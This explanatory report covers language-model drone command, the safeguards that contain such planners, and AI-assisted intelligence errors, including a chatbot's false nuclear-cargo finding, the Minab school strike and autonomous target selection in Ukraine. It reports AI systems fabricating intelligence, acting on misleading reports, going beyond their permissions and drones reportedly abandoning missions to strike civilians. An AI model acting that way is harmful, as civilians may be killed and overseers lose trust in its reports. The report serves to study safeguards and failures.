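The restriction is easier to lose than the destination. Ameri and colleagues' format consists of an action, an addressee, optional parameters and a confidence score. It has no separate field for places to avoid, so the hospital would have to go in the optional parameters. If the model leaves it out, the command is still complete and correctly formatted, so the later stages can't detect the omission. The order also gives no distance for "clear". An operator may mean 500 metres, because patients need quiet, while the software assumes 50 because that is enough to avoid a collision.

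### Coordinates, heights and timing

Even when the plan contains the right places, the next programs can misread its numbers if they assume a different reference. Some robotics software lists positions as east, north and up, while many flight controllers use north, east and down. If a program swaps the first two numbers, a survey point 800 metres north and 300 metres east of take-off becomes one 300 metres north and 800 metres east. The drone would arrive about 700 metres from the right place. Both points are equally far from take-off, so a circular boundary centred on the take-off point would not reveal the mistake.

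Height is commonly measured from at least three references: the take-off point, sea level and the ground directly below the aircraft. If the take-off point lies 150 metres above sea level, a height of "60 metres" measured from sea level is 90 metres underground at that point. If the north bank is a hill 40 metres higher than the take-off point, a drone flying 60 metres above take-off passes only 20 metres over the hilltop.

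In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) describe DroneServer, which gives a language model 98 functions for controlling a drone. It has separate functions for different reference frames because guessing the wrong one endangers the aircraft. Another function makes the model wait. Without it, they explain, a model orders the take-off and then immediately orders the flight to the first point, and the drone can fly into the ground before it has gained height.

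A correct plan can also become wrong before the drone arrives. If the planner uses yesterday's picture of the north bank, the plan won't account for a crane that went up this morning or a first-aid tent now standing in the survey area.

### How small errors add up

To carry out the example order, the system must complete about twelve steps correctly. It must recognise four spoken details (the drone, the task with its location, the height and the restriction) and find two places on the map. It must then choose the right height reference, lay out the survey lines, put the coordinates in the right order, upload the whole plan, wait for take-off to finish and detect when the survey is complete. If *n* independent steps each succeed with probability *p* and nobody corrects mistakes, they all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ.

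If a mission has twelve independent steps, each 99 per cent reliable, the chance that it contains no errors is 0.99¹² = 0.886. About one mission in nine would contain at least one error, even though each step looks almost perfect when tested separately. The share of error-free missions would fall to 54 per cent if each step were 95 per cent reliable, and rise to almost 99 per cent if each were 99.9 per cent reliable.

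Real steps are rarely independent. A bad microphone can spoil three details at once, so for the same error rate per step, fewer missions tend to contain an error. People and software also correct some mistakes. If a review before take-off caught and fixed four in five of the faulty missions, the share with an error would fall from 11.4 to 2.3 per cent. So although the formula shows why a planner's score on single commands is a poor guide to its performance on whole missions, it can't predict how often a particular system will fail.

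DroneServer's long missions illustrate dependent errors. A simple script with no language model completed a 37.8-minute survey in simulation despite losing its connection for four minutes. When language models supervised the same mission, six of nine scored attempts failed. Ramos Silva and Burke trace much of the difficulty with multi-step missions to information that existed only in the model's working text, such as where the mission began, which legs it included and what counted as finished. The software's functions also reported on the whole mission when they had data only on the current leg, and the models acted on those reports. The authors' remedy is for mission status to come from the component that actually tracks the mission. A more capable model that received the same misleading message might still stop early.

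### What the tests of planners measured

Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella (2026), in *PEACE*, built a planner that calls a language model once. The model receives the order, the drone's state and a list of nearby objects with their positions, and writes the whole plan as a sequence of function calls. "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters" becomes one call to take off to 5 metres and another to move forward 3 metres. A separate program carries out the sequence and calls the model again only if a step fails. This makes the plan easy to inspect, and the log records both the plan and what the drone did.

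The researchers tried 108 written orders in nine categories in a flight simulator, from simple take-offs to searches, multi-step missions and eight orders that would break a safety rule. Orders with explicit numbers produced the most reliable plans, because each number in the order matches one in a function call. The study reports no success rates, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. It does describe three recurring failures:

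- The model sometimes wrote a plan that broke the required format or a mission rule. The validator caught these plans, and the mission either stopped or went back to the model for a new plan.
- The detector sometimes failed to find the object in the order, or the software could not estimate its distance reliably. After a long run of uncertain detections, the planner produced plans that no longer did anything useful.
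- The safety check sometimes rejected a movement that would have broken a limit. The drone stayed within its limits, but the mission failed.

An undetected failure in one step could also ruin the rest of a multi-step mission. Because the model plans everything in advance, the system handles moving objects poorly. If a car drives away after the plan is ready, the drone still flies to the car's old position, and the planner can correct this only if a function call fails.

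*α³-Bench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) reports much better results. It evaluated 17 language models available by late 2025, and 13 of the 16 in its main comparison had a task success rate of 1.00. But the benchmark is entirely text. Each model had to write a complete mission as a dialogue between a drone agent and its supervisor, ending in a final report in a fixed format. The benchmark used fixed prompts in place of a supervisor and synthetic sensor readings. A mission counted as successful if the record showed it as completed and the format was valid, so no drone had to reach the recorded location, either in the air or in a flight simulator.

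The success rate also leaves out missions that the model failed to write in a valid format within three tries. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview has a success rate of 1.00, but 48 per cent of its attempts at a mission failed in this way. If those counted as failures, its success rate would be about 0.52.

A mission could also count as a success if the drone flew unsafely, for example over the hospital. The benchmark's safety score starts at 1 and loses 0.25 for breaking an altitude limit or draining the battery below 5 per cent, and 0.5 for entering a no-fly zone or flying too close to another drone. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.00 for success and 0.88 for safety. It would get that safety score if, for example, it entered a no-fly zone in 24 per cent of missions and broke no other rule. The benchmark is a reasonable test of whether a model can keep to a required format through a long exchange, and several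 models passed it easily.

Ramos Silva and Burke's tests are closer to flying. In more than 1,000 simulated flights, they ran eleven models from four providers through a suite of ten missions, six of which involved flying. Eight of the models completed at least 90 per cent of the flying missions. They then used the same software with real quadcopters. Models from five providers flew a mission that was not in the suite, with a human safety pilot ready to take over, and all ten flights succeeded. These flights are good evidence that current models can carry out a short mission on a real aircraft, but weaker evidence about rare failures, because a system that fails one flight in ten would still complete ten in a row about a third of the time.

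These results also show how quickly the field has moved. Yuan and colleagues describe five levels of automation, from a model that only interprets the order to one that flies the aircraft by itself. In 2025 they placed their own system at the lowest level and judged language models too limited for safety-critical flight. Ramos Silva and Burke place DroneServer at the fourth level, where the model itself issues flight commands.

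Orders that depend on what the drone sees are much harder. In the real-world tests of *AirNav* (2026), models had to follow natural route instructions using camera images. The best model completed 53 of 200 tasks, and two older methods completed one and two. A model can copy "fly to this point at 60 metres" almost directly into a function call. To carry out "follow the river until you see a white building", which may sound just as simple to an operator, the model must also recognise the right river and building, so errors in image recognition can also make it fail.

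*When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 52 developers, found few such planners in service. Twenty-one respondents had started a project that combined drones with language models, and four of those projects were in use. The developers rated the maturity of nine uses from 1 to 5, and none averaged as high as 3. Interpreting orders scored 2.89, writing control commands 2.51 and planning for several drones 2.40. When respondents could choose more than one design, 82.7 per cent chose one in which the model assists with planning and decisions, and 26.9 per cent chose one in which it controls the flight directly. Only about 7 per cent of the developers contacted replied, and the survey predates the newest models. The most common reason for not starting a project, though, was that existing technology already met the developers' needs, and better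 models alone may not change that.

### Is natural language the bottleneck?

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone argues that better models will not solve the underlying problem. He defines a command as a way to control another's behaviour without direct force, and compares how well different languages do this. In a programming language, each expression has one meaning and the programmer must state everything the machine needs, whereas in everyday language the same words can mean several things and the listener has to fill in what the speaker leaves out. He argues that some ambiguity was useful because people evolved everyday language to deal with relatives, allies and rivals.

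Armed forces have long tried to reduce this ambiguity with standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders and the practice of repeating orders back. These methods help partly because soldiers share training and assumptions. A commander doesn't normally need to tell a patrol to avoid casualties, for example. Freestone thinks a language model can't be relied on to infer such unstated intentions, and it can't be punished or embarrassed when it gets an order wrong. He concludes that the models will improve but "the medium [natural language] will not". He recommends that the Australian Army use language models for low-stakes work such as summaries and translation. He also recommends that it keep AI agents from issuing orders or interacting directly with command systems, whereas the Pentagon is moving in the opposite direction with its orchestrator contest.

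The voice studies support part of his argument. "Stop what you are doing" could mean that the drone should hover or come home, and a better microphone won't resolve the ambiguity. In the study of untrained users, intent recognition reached only 80 per cent on spontaneous speech, even with perfect transcripts. "Keep clear of the hospital" is similarly ambiguous because it doesn't specify a distance.

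Other failures have little to do with everyday language. DroneServer's long missions went wrong largely because software reported the mission's status badly, and the AirNav tasks also required the model to recognise places. Confusion over height references is a bigger problem for Freestone's argument, because it can arise even between programs that exchange exact numbers in a formal language. Formal languages remove only the ambiguities their designers thought to address, so a field that contains "60" is still ambiguous unless someone specifies whether the 60 metres are measured from sea level or from the take-off point.

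Menus, the alternative to spoken orders, also allow mistakes, since a tired operator can select the wrong hospital or type a wrong digit. None of these studies compares the error rates of spoken orders and menus for the same missions, so they don't show that natural language makes command less reliable overall. Freestone recommends that a system ask the operator when an order has two plausible meanings, and the studies show that it should. His stricter recommendation, to keep language models out of operations, makes more sense for open-ended orders than for "climb to 60 metres". He also bases it on his concern about planted instructions, which work because a language model receives orders and data in the same form.

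### What the safeguards stop and what they miss

All the planners described here leave steering to conventional software. The autopilot corrects the aircraft's balance hundreds of times a second, while a language model took 4 to 8 seconds to respond in the study of untrained users. Because the autopilot works separately, the drone stays level even if the model is slow, loses its connection or writes nonsense. The model can still send the drone to the wrong place, so designers add checks between the plan and the autopilot.

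A fixed plan format limits the actions the model can include in a plan. In Ameri and colleagues' design, an action outside the permitted list becomes "unknown", and the system rejects an action that makes no sense in the drone's current state, such as landing when it is already on the ground. A plan can fit the format and still contain an action the operator did not want. Ramos Silva and Burke cite a test on small electronic devices in which format checks alone rejected none of 138 attempts to go beyond the caller's permissions.

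Read-back gives the operator a chance to catch such mistakes. Ameri and colleagues' rules require confirmation for critical commands like "abort", however confident the model is, and for other commands when its confidence falls below a threshold. Freestone prefers a back-brief, in which the system explains in its own words what it is about to do. Both take time, and a system that constantly asks for confirmation becomes unusable. If the system answers, "Surveying the north bank, avoiding the hospital," the operator still can't tell whether it has picked the right hospital. A map with the chosen building outlined, the route drawn and the height labelled "above take-off point" would let the operator see the mistake.

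The validator in PEACE works independently of the language model and checks every movement against an altitude band and a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft may not cross. If the model outputs a height outside the band, the validator changes it to the nearest permitted value. If a movement would cross the geofence, the validator cancels it and reports the failure to the planner.

Changing the height keeps the drone within its limits, but it can hide an error. Suppose the permitted band runs from 10 to 120 metres, and confusion between height above sea level and height above ground produces a command to fly 90 metres underground. The validator would raise the height to 10 metres, and the drone would set off at treetop height. Rejecting the command and asking the operator would be safer for an error this large.

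DroneServer also applies its checks outside the model, which can't switch them off. On long missions that it manages itself, the server sends the drone home when its battery reaches 25 per cent or it crosses the geofence, and orders it to land when the battery reaches 10 per cent. In 110 simulated trials designed to provoke a geofence violation, no drone left the permitted zone. This is the clearest evidence here that a simple external check can contain a language model's mistakes, at least for the boundary it checks.

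A control barrier function works closer to the aircraft's movements. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-LLM*, set out the standard definition. Let *x* be the aircraft's state, such as its position and speed, and *u* the control command. The aircraft moves according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, f(x) is the part that happens without any command and g(x)u is the effect of the command. Engineers choose a smooth function h(x) so that the safe set contains exactly the states with h(x) ≥ 0. For the hospital, h could be the distance to the edge of a circular keep-out zone. It is positive outside the zone, zero at the edge and negative inside. At every moment, the controller may use only commands that satisfy

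L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command *u*. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets the drone approach the zone quickly from far away but only more slowly as it gets closer, and at the edge h must not decrease at all. A drone that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition therefore stays there.

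Suppose α(h) is 0.5 × h, with distance in metres and time in seconds. At 40 metres from the zone, the drone may approach at up to 20 metres a second. At 10 metres the limit is 5, and at the edge it is zero. If the language model's plan requires a faster approach, the controller can replace the command with the closest one that meets the condition.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the guarantee relies strictly on an accurate mathematical model of the aircraft's dynamics, so strong wind or an unexpected load can weaken it. If satellite navigation is off by 15 metres, the drone can be 15 metres inside the zone while the calculated h is still zero. The function also protects only the area someone has defined, so the drone can satisfy the constraint even if the circle is around the wrong hospital.

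| Safeguard | An error it can stop | An error it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan format | An invented action or a missing drone number | A permitted action the operator did not order |
| Read-back or back-brief | "Drone three" instead of "drone two" | The wrong hospital, if the system repeats only the word |
| Validator | A climb above the altitude limit or a route beyond the battery's range | A permitted flight to the wrong building |
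| Geofence | A flight outside the assigned area | Swapped coordinates that still fall inside the area |
| Control barrier function | An approach too fast to stop before a keep-out zone | A flight over a hospital that nobody entered as a zone |

If the language model drops "keep clear of the hospital" and the operator doesn't notice, the other safeguards can all work correctly while the drone flies over the building. One solution is to store protected sites separately and have the validator add them to every plan, whether or not the order mentions them. Someone would still have to keep that list up to date, because it would otherwise miss new sites, such as a first-aid tent set up that morning.

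## False statements in intelligence reports and target lists

A drone can follow its route correctly and still reach the wrong building if the target list contains a mistake. Target lists come from intelligence reports and databases, which staff increasingly read through a decision aid, software that sorts, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides. In 2026, a false statement produced by a chatbot nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. The same year, a false statement that had been in a military database for years contributed to a strike that killed more than 100 children at a school in Iran.

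### How a decision aid combines its sources

To compare drone video with an intercepted phone call, software first turns each into short records. A record from drone video might contain a detector's label, a position, a time and a confidence score. A record of an intercept might contain a translated transcript and the transmitter's estimated position. A database entry on a building might give its coordinates, its category and the date of its last review.

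The software then matches records that seem to be about the same thing, mostly by place, time and name. A bad match attaches a correct fact to the wrong object. For example, if an intercepted call can be located only to within 300 metres, dozens of buildings may lie within that distance, and the software may link the call to the one already labelled as military.

Finally, the software shows the matched records on a map or passes a selection of them to a language model, which writes a summary. The model works only from that selection, so the summary can't reflect a note in a database the software doesn't search, or a detail that an earlier step dropped, such as a low confidence score or a date from ten years ago.

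Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Having many inputs is reassuring only if they are independent. For example, twenty reports about a building add little if nineteen of them took its description from a single old entry.

### An invented fact, an old record and a missing check

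Suppose a drone films two trucks outside a building on a Tuesday. A database entry from 2016 lists the building as an army depot, and an intercepted call from that morning mentions "a delivery". The language model writes, "The army depot received ammunition on Tuesday."

None of the sources mentions ammunition, so that detail is a hallucination, which an analyst can find by comparing the sentence with the sources. The words "army depot" would pass the same comparison because they match the database entry. If the army left in 2018 and a food wholesaler moved in, the sentence is false even though the model repeated its source accurately. To notice that, the analyst needs newer information about the building, such as a recent picture or a business directory.

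An officer who reads the summary may also assume that the software warns about old entries, and so conclude that an entry without a warning is current. But if the software never checks the dates, old entries will carry no warning either, and a better language model would not change that. The unit could test for this by entering a record it knows is out of date and seeing whether a warning appears.

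### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on 18 September in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted transmissions) and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.

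The military began preparing to intercept the ship, according to four people familiar with the episode. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN article in which two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and two said military planes were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the analyst's report only shortly before the operation was due to start, and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

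The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the operation did not go ahead and the ship continued its voyage. One source told CNN that the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

People caught this error by going back to the intelligence behind the report, but only after the report had set aircraft and boarding teams in motion. Nobody has said publicly what prompted them to look. If it was a routine last check, the procedure worked, though with little time to spare, but if one officer happened to have doubts, the next false report might get through.

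The account is based on CNN's anonymous sources. Many other outlets have repeated it, but they all rely on CNN and do not independently confirm it. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

### How the standard format hid the chatbot

Readers can recognize a chatbot's answer in a chat window, but not in a standard report unless its author labels it. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable. According to The Maritime Executive, the report on the Chinese ship looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate.

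A claim can also be stated with more certainty as it moves from one document to the next. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so this example uses an invented cargo. A manifest lists "pump parts, 40 crates". A chatbot answers that such parts could have a use in a nuclear programme. The finished report states that the ship is carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. It presents a possibility as a fact and omits the words "pump parts", which might have made a reader suspicious.

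The second use of AI may have involved no error. A model that puts a finding into a standard format is supposed to preserve its content, so it will preserve a false finding too. A reviewer who compared the report with the chatbot's answer might have found no discrepancy, and would have had to compare the report with the manifest to find the error.

Losing track of the source can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose two analysts each wrongly report weapons on one harmless ship in ten. If they work independently, both will be wrong about one harmless ship in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). That rises to one in ten if the second analyst repeats the first one's report, yet the commander still sees two reports that agree. A decision aid might summarise them as "multiple reports indicate". There is no sign that this happened with the Chinese ship, but such double counting is hard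 to notice when a report doesn't name its source.

A source line after each claim would keep the missing information. It could give the document and its date, and state whether a person or a model drew the conclusion. For the ship, it might have read, "Chatbot's inference from the manifest, not checked." A language model may still cite a genuine document that doesn't support the claim, so someone has to read the document.

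### What is unknown about the ship

CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. A former senior official said the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that it was GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, but found no evidence either way. Secret signals intelligence should never be entered into that portal, so if the analyst used it, there was a security breach as well as a factual error.

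Accounts also differ on how the classified material reached the chatbot. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* states that the analyst supplied it. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes the chatbot as combining public sources with intelligence held by the government. If the analyst pasted in the text, they could have checked the answer against it immediately, but if the chatbot searched government databases itself, they might never have seen the passages it used.

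The error may not have been a hallucination in the strict sense. One of CNN's sources called it one, but the published facts would also fit a model misreading an ambiguous item on a real manifest. Nobody can tell which happened without seeing the manifest and the chatbot's answer.

TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no public information on which checks the report passed before it reached the people preparing the operation. TechRadar also says it is unclear whether the analyst knew of the error, while The Maritime Executive states that the analyst did not notice it.

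One source told CNN that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Nobody can estimate how common they are without a count of the errors and of the reports that analysts wrote with AI. Officials said that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. Some said AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to work faster. Several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. These are insiders' impressions, and experiments on overreliance are a better guide to how often people miss a model's errors.

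### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab and its grounds. The strike is still relevant to drone operations because the site went through Maven, which also takes in drone footage, and because a false entry on a target list is just as dangerous when a commander assigns a drone to the target.

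Sources give different death tolls. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted more than 150, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reports 168 civilians killed in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). The Pakistani channel ARY News reports 182 dead, 168 students and 14 teachers, in *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026).

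The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The US military had classified the site as a Guard facility and never corrected the entry. Commercial satellite pictures show that new walls and entrances separated the school from the base, apparently by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the site operated openly as a school.

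At least one US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the main target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting from June.

The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Outdated data was also a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data was 10 or 20 years old. A language model that relied on this database would have described the school as a Guard facility even if it never invented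 anything.

Old imagery is the other common explanation. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But a picture taken seven years before the strike would date from early 2019, about two years after the walls went up and after the picture with the play markings, so its age alone couldn't explain the mistake. It may have lacked the necessary detail, or the people who looked at it may have seen what the label led them to expect. Alternatively, the picture may have been seven years old when someone last reviewed the site, and therefore even older by 2026. The published accounts don't establish which of these happened.

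### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. In earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes.

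At this scale, even a careful process lets some errors through. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 entries are dangerously out of date. If reviewers catch nine of them, one remains on the list. If they catch only half because they are in a hurry, five remain. These figures are invented, and the real error rates for the Iran campaign are not public.

Laurie Blank, a special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office from 2022 to 2024, sees less excuse for haste when targets are chosen in advance. She told Bloomberg that a unit under attack has to respond without time to plan, whereas the United States chose when to start this operation. Her argument applies to Minab because the site was a fixed building on a list of targets for the first day.

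Two further reviews might have caught the error. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step for the opening day of a campaign. US Central Command, which conducted the strike, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether the command used the vetting process.

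The other review would have come from civilian-harm specialists, who map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether civilians are present and work out less dangerous ways to strike. None of them examined the Minab site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut several of these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in total, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. Commanders had also decided not to involve the group in planning. The review was not mandatory, though officials said it had become routine in recent years. Bloomberg reports that it is unclear whether the review would have raised doubts about the school. A specialist who mapped the surroundings from current pictures would have had a good chance of noticing a playground, though one who relied on the same database entry could have missed the school.

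### How far the software was to blame

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry say that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence on potential targets. It is not clear why they expected this.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

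Both accounts could be true. Software can do everything its contract requires while its users rely on a check that the contract doesn't include. In that case the program would not have malfunctioned, but its screens may still have made old information look current, and the training may not have explained what the system did not check. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published what Maven displayed about the age of the Minab entry.

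Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, holds the military responsible. He said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a profession over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people for the work. He helped bring AI into the US military, so he may be inclined to defend the technology, but the history of the database entry supports his view. People had overlooked the evidence or failed to pass it on for years before the software turned the old entry into a recommended target.

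That history doesn't rule out the officials' explanation, because a false entry becomes deadly only if nobody catches it before the strike. Staff once spent hours preparing a list, which gave them chances to notice a playground, and the faster process may have removed some of those chances. The strongest evidence for the software's role would be records showing that reviewers skipped a check because they believed Maven had already done it. If they opened the file, looked at the old picture and accepted it, slower software might not have prevented the strike on the school.

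After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inaccuracies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. For Minab, such a check could have compared the database entry with a public map or, if the systems had been connected, with the 2019 note. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and having a person review any conflict. The new functions suggest, as does the officials' account, that Maven lacked an adequate check of this kind before the strike. How well they work is unknown, because "some anomalies" doesn't show how many errors they missed or how many false warnings they gave. They could also encourage the same overreliance if staff again assume that a target is safe to strike because the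 software gave no warning.

No public evidence shows that a model chose the school on its own. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Bloomberg reports that the site was entered into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and was later among those recommended for the first day. This doesn't establish whether a language model, an ordinary ranking program or a person recommended it. The Vals AI test, in which some models marked the school on satellite pictures, took place months later and doesn't establish this either.

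### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon began its full inquiry in March 2026. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months, yet the department still described the incident as under investigation. In October, advisers to Hegseth told some staff that they intended to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. There was still no sign of its release in early December.

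ARY News wrote in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility for the Minab school strike, but its source was a New York Times article about preliminary findings. The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts had identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess.

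In September, the UN mission found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It saw reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Its report is not binding, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed it by saying the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights. The finding concerns the duty to verify a target, which applies whether the false information comes from a database, an analyst or a chatbot.

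In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role AI, including Maven, played in identifying the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly because of the investigation. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. As long as the Pentagon describes the investigation as ongoing, it could argue that the 30 days have not begun.

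## Target recognition on board the aircraft

Staff could have taken the school in Minab off the target list at any time before launch. On a small attack drone, software may pick or change the target during the flight, sometimes after the radio link has failed and nobody can correct it.

### Why jamming moves recognition onto the drone

A jammer transmits strong radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, which drowns out the pilot's commands and the video. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials, describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot can therefore lose control of a drone just before it reaches a tank. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even when the link works,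 the picture may arrive two or three seconds late, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 40 to 60 metres in that time.

With terminal guidance, the pilot selects the target from outside the jammer's range, and software on the drone then steers it using the camera image. A fibre-optic cable also defeats jamming, but Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, notes that the cable's weight reduces payload and flight time.

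Jammers also interfere with satellite navigation. On flights more than 50 kilometres behind the front, some Ukrainian drones compare the ground below with stored satellite images to work out where they are, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026).

Onboard target recognition mainly uses object detectors and simpler trackers. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of the Ukrainian guidance company The Fourth Law, says in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that his software is "very different" from the data-centre AI that powers Claude. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers train small models on small sets of images so that the models run on cheap chips and are quick to update.

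### Following an object or choosing one

The Fourth Law demonstrated its drone guidance software to NPR in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot selected an old car on a dirt road, and a red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock. He let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. Because the pilot had already chosen the target, the software only had to keep it in view.

A tracker can follow an object without identifying it. Bondar writes that the guidance system on Russia's mass-produced Molniya drone follows something that moves and stands out from its background, but does not classify it. It would follow a tractor as readily as a tank, and only the pilot can tell them apart.

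Other systems combine target tracking with object recognition. In The Telegraph India's *‘No way without AI’*, a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says his guidance system tracks the target but also has a "memory bank" of objects it was trained on, such as cars and motorcycles. If he sets his mark while a car is still two or three kilometres away, the system adjusts to the car. This helps if he meant to target the car, but if he meant a dugout beside the road, it could send the drone to a vehicle that nobody chose.

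When a drone selects its own targets, people choose the search area and the types of object to attack before launch. The software then searches the area and attacks an object that matches. No person positively identifies the individual object before the attack. An officer can approve "vehicles on this road" without knowing who will be driving there half an hour later.

In March 2025 CSIS found no autonomy of this kind on the battlefield in Ukraine. A year later Bondar judged that Russia had "likely" fielded it in the V2U drone, which reportedly carries an object detector. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, but those recovered in October and November did not. Without any radio link, an operator cannot see what the drone has selected or cancel the attack.

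Bondar also describes a reported case from May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a gathering of vehicles and civilians, left their planned mission, circled, and attacked. She takes this as a sign that the drones chose their own target. But drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so a person may have redirected the seven.

Ukraine's official position is that a human still decides on every strike. However, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation (*NYT*, 2026).

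### What can go wrong after the lock

Suppose a pilot locks on to an army lorry from one kilometre away and the link to the drone then fails. At 20 metres a second, the drone takes 50 seconds to arrive. In each new frame, the tracker looks for the region that best matches the lorry. If the lorry passes behind a bus, the bus may be the best match for a moment, and the tracker may then keep following the bus.

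Software that classifies objects has a different weakness, its fixed list of labels. CSIS describes a kit from the company ZIR System that recognises tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. An ambulance based on a minivan could be labelled "minivan", which would be correct but would not show that the vehicle is legally protected. A pilot might notice the red cross on its side. A drone that attacks by label would need training to recognise that marking and a rule against attacking vehicles that carry it.

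The scene can also change after launch. The soldiers in the lorry may climb out and surrender, or the driver may stop beside a queue of civilians. The risk grows the longer the drone flies unsupervised. A self-selecting drone with 40 kilometres to fly at the same speed would be in the air for more than half an hour, still relying on what people knew at launch. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

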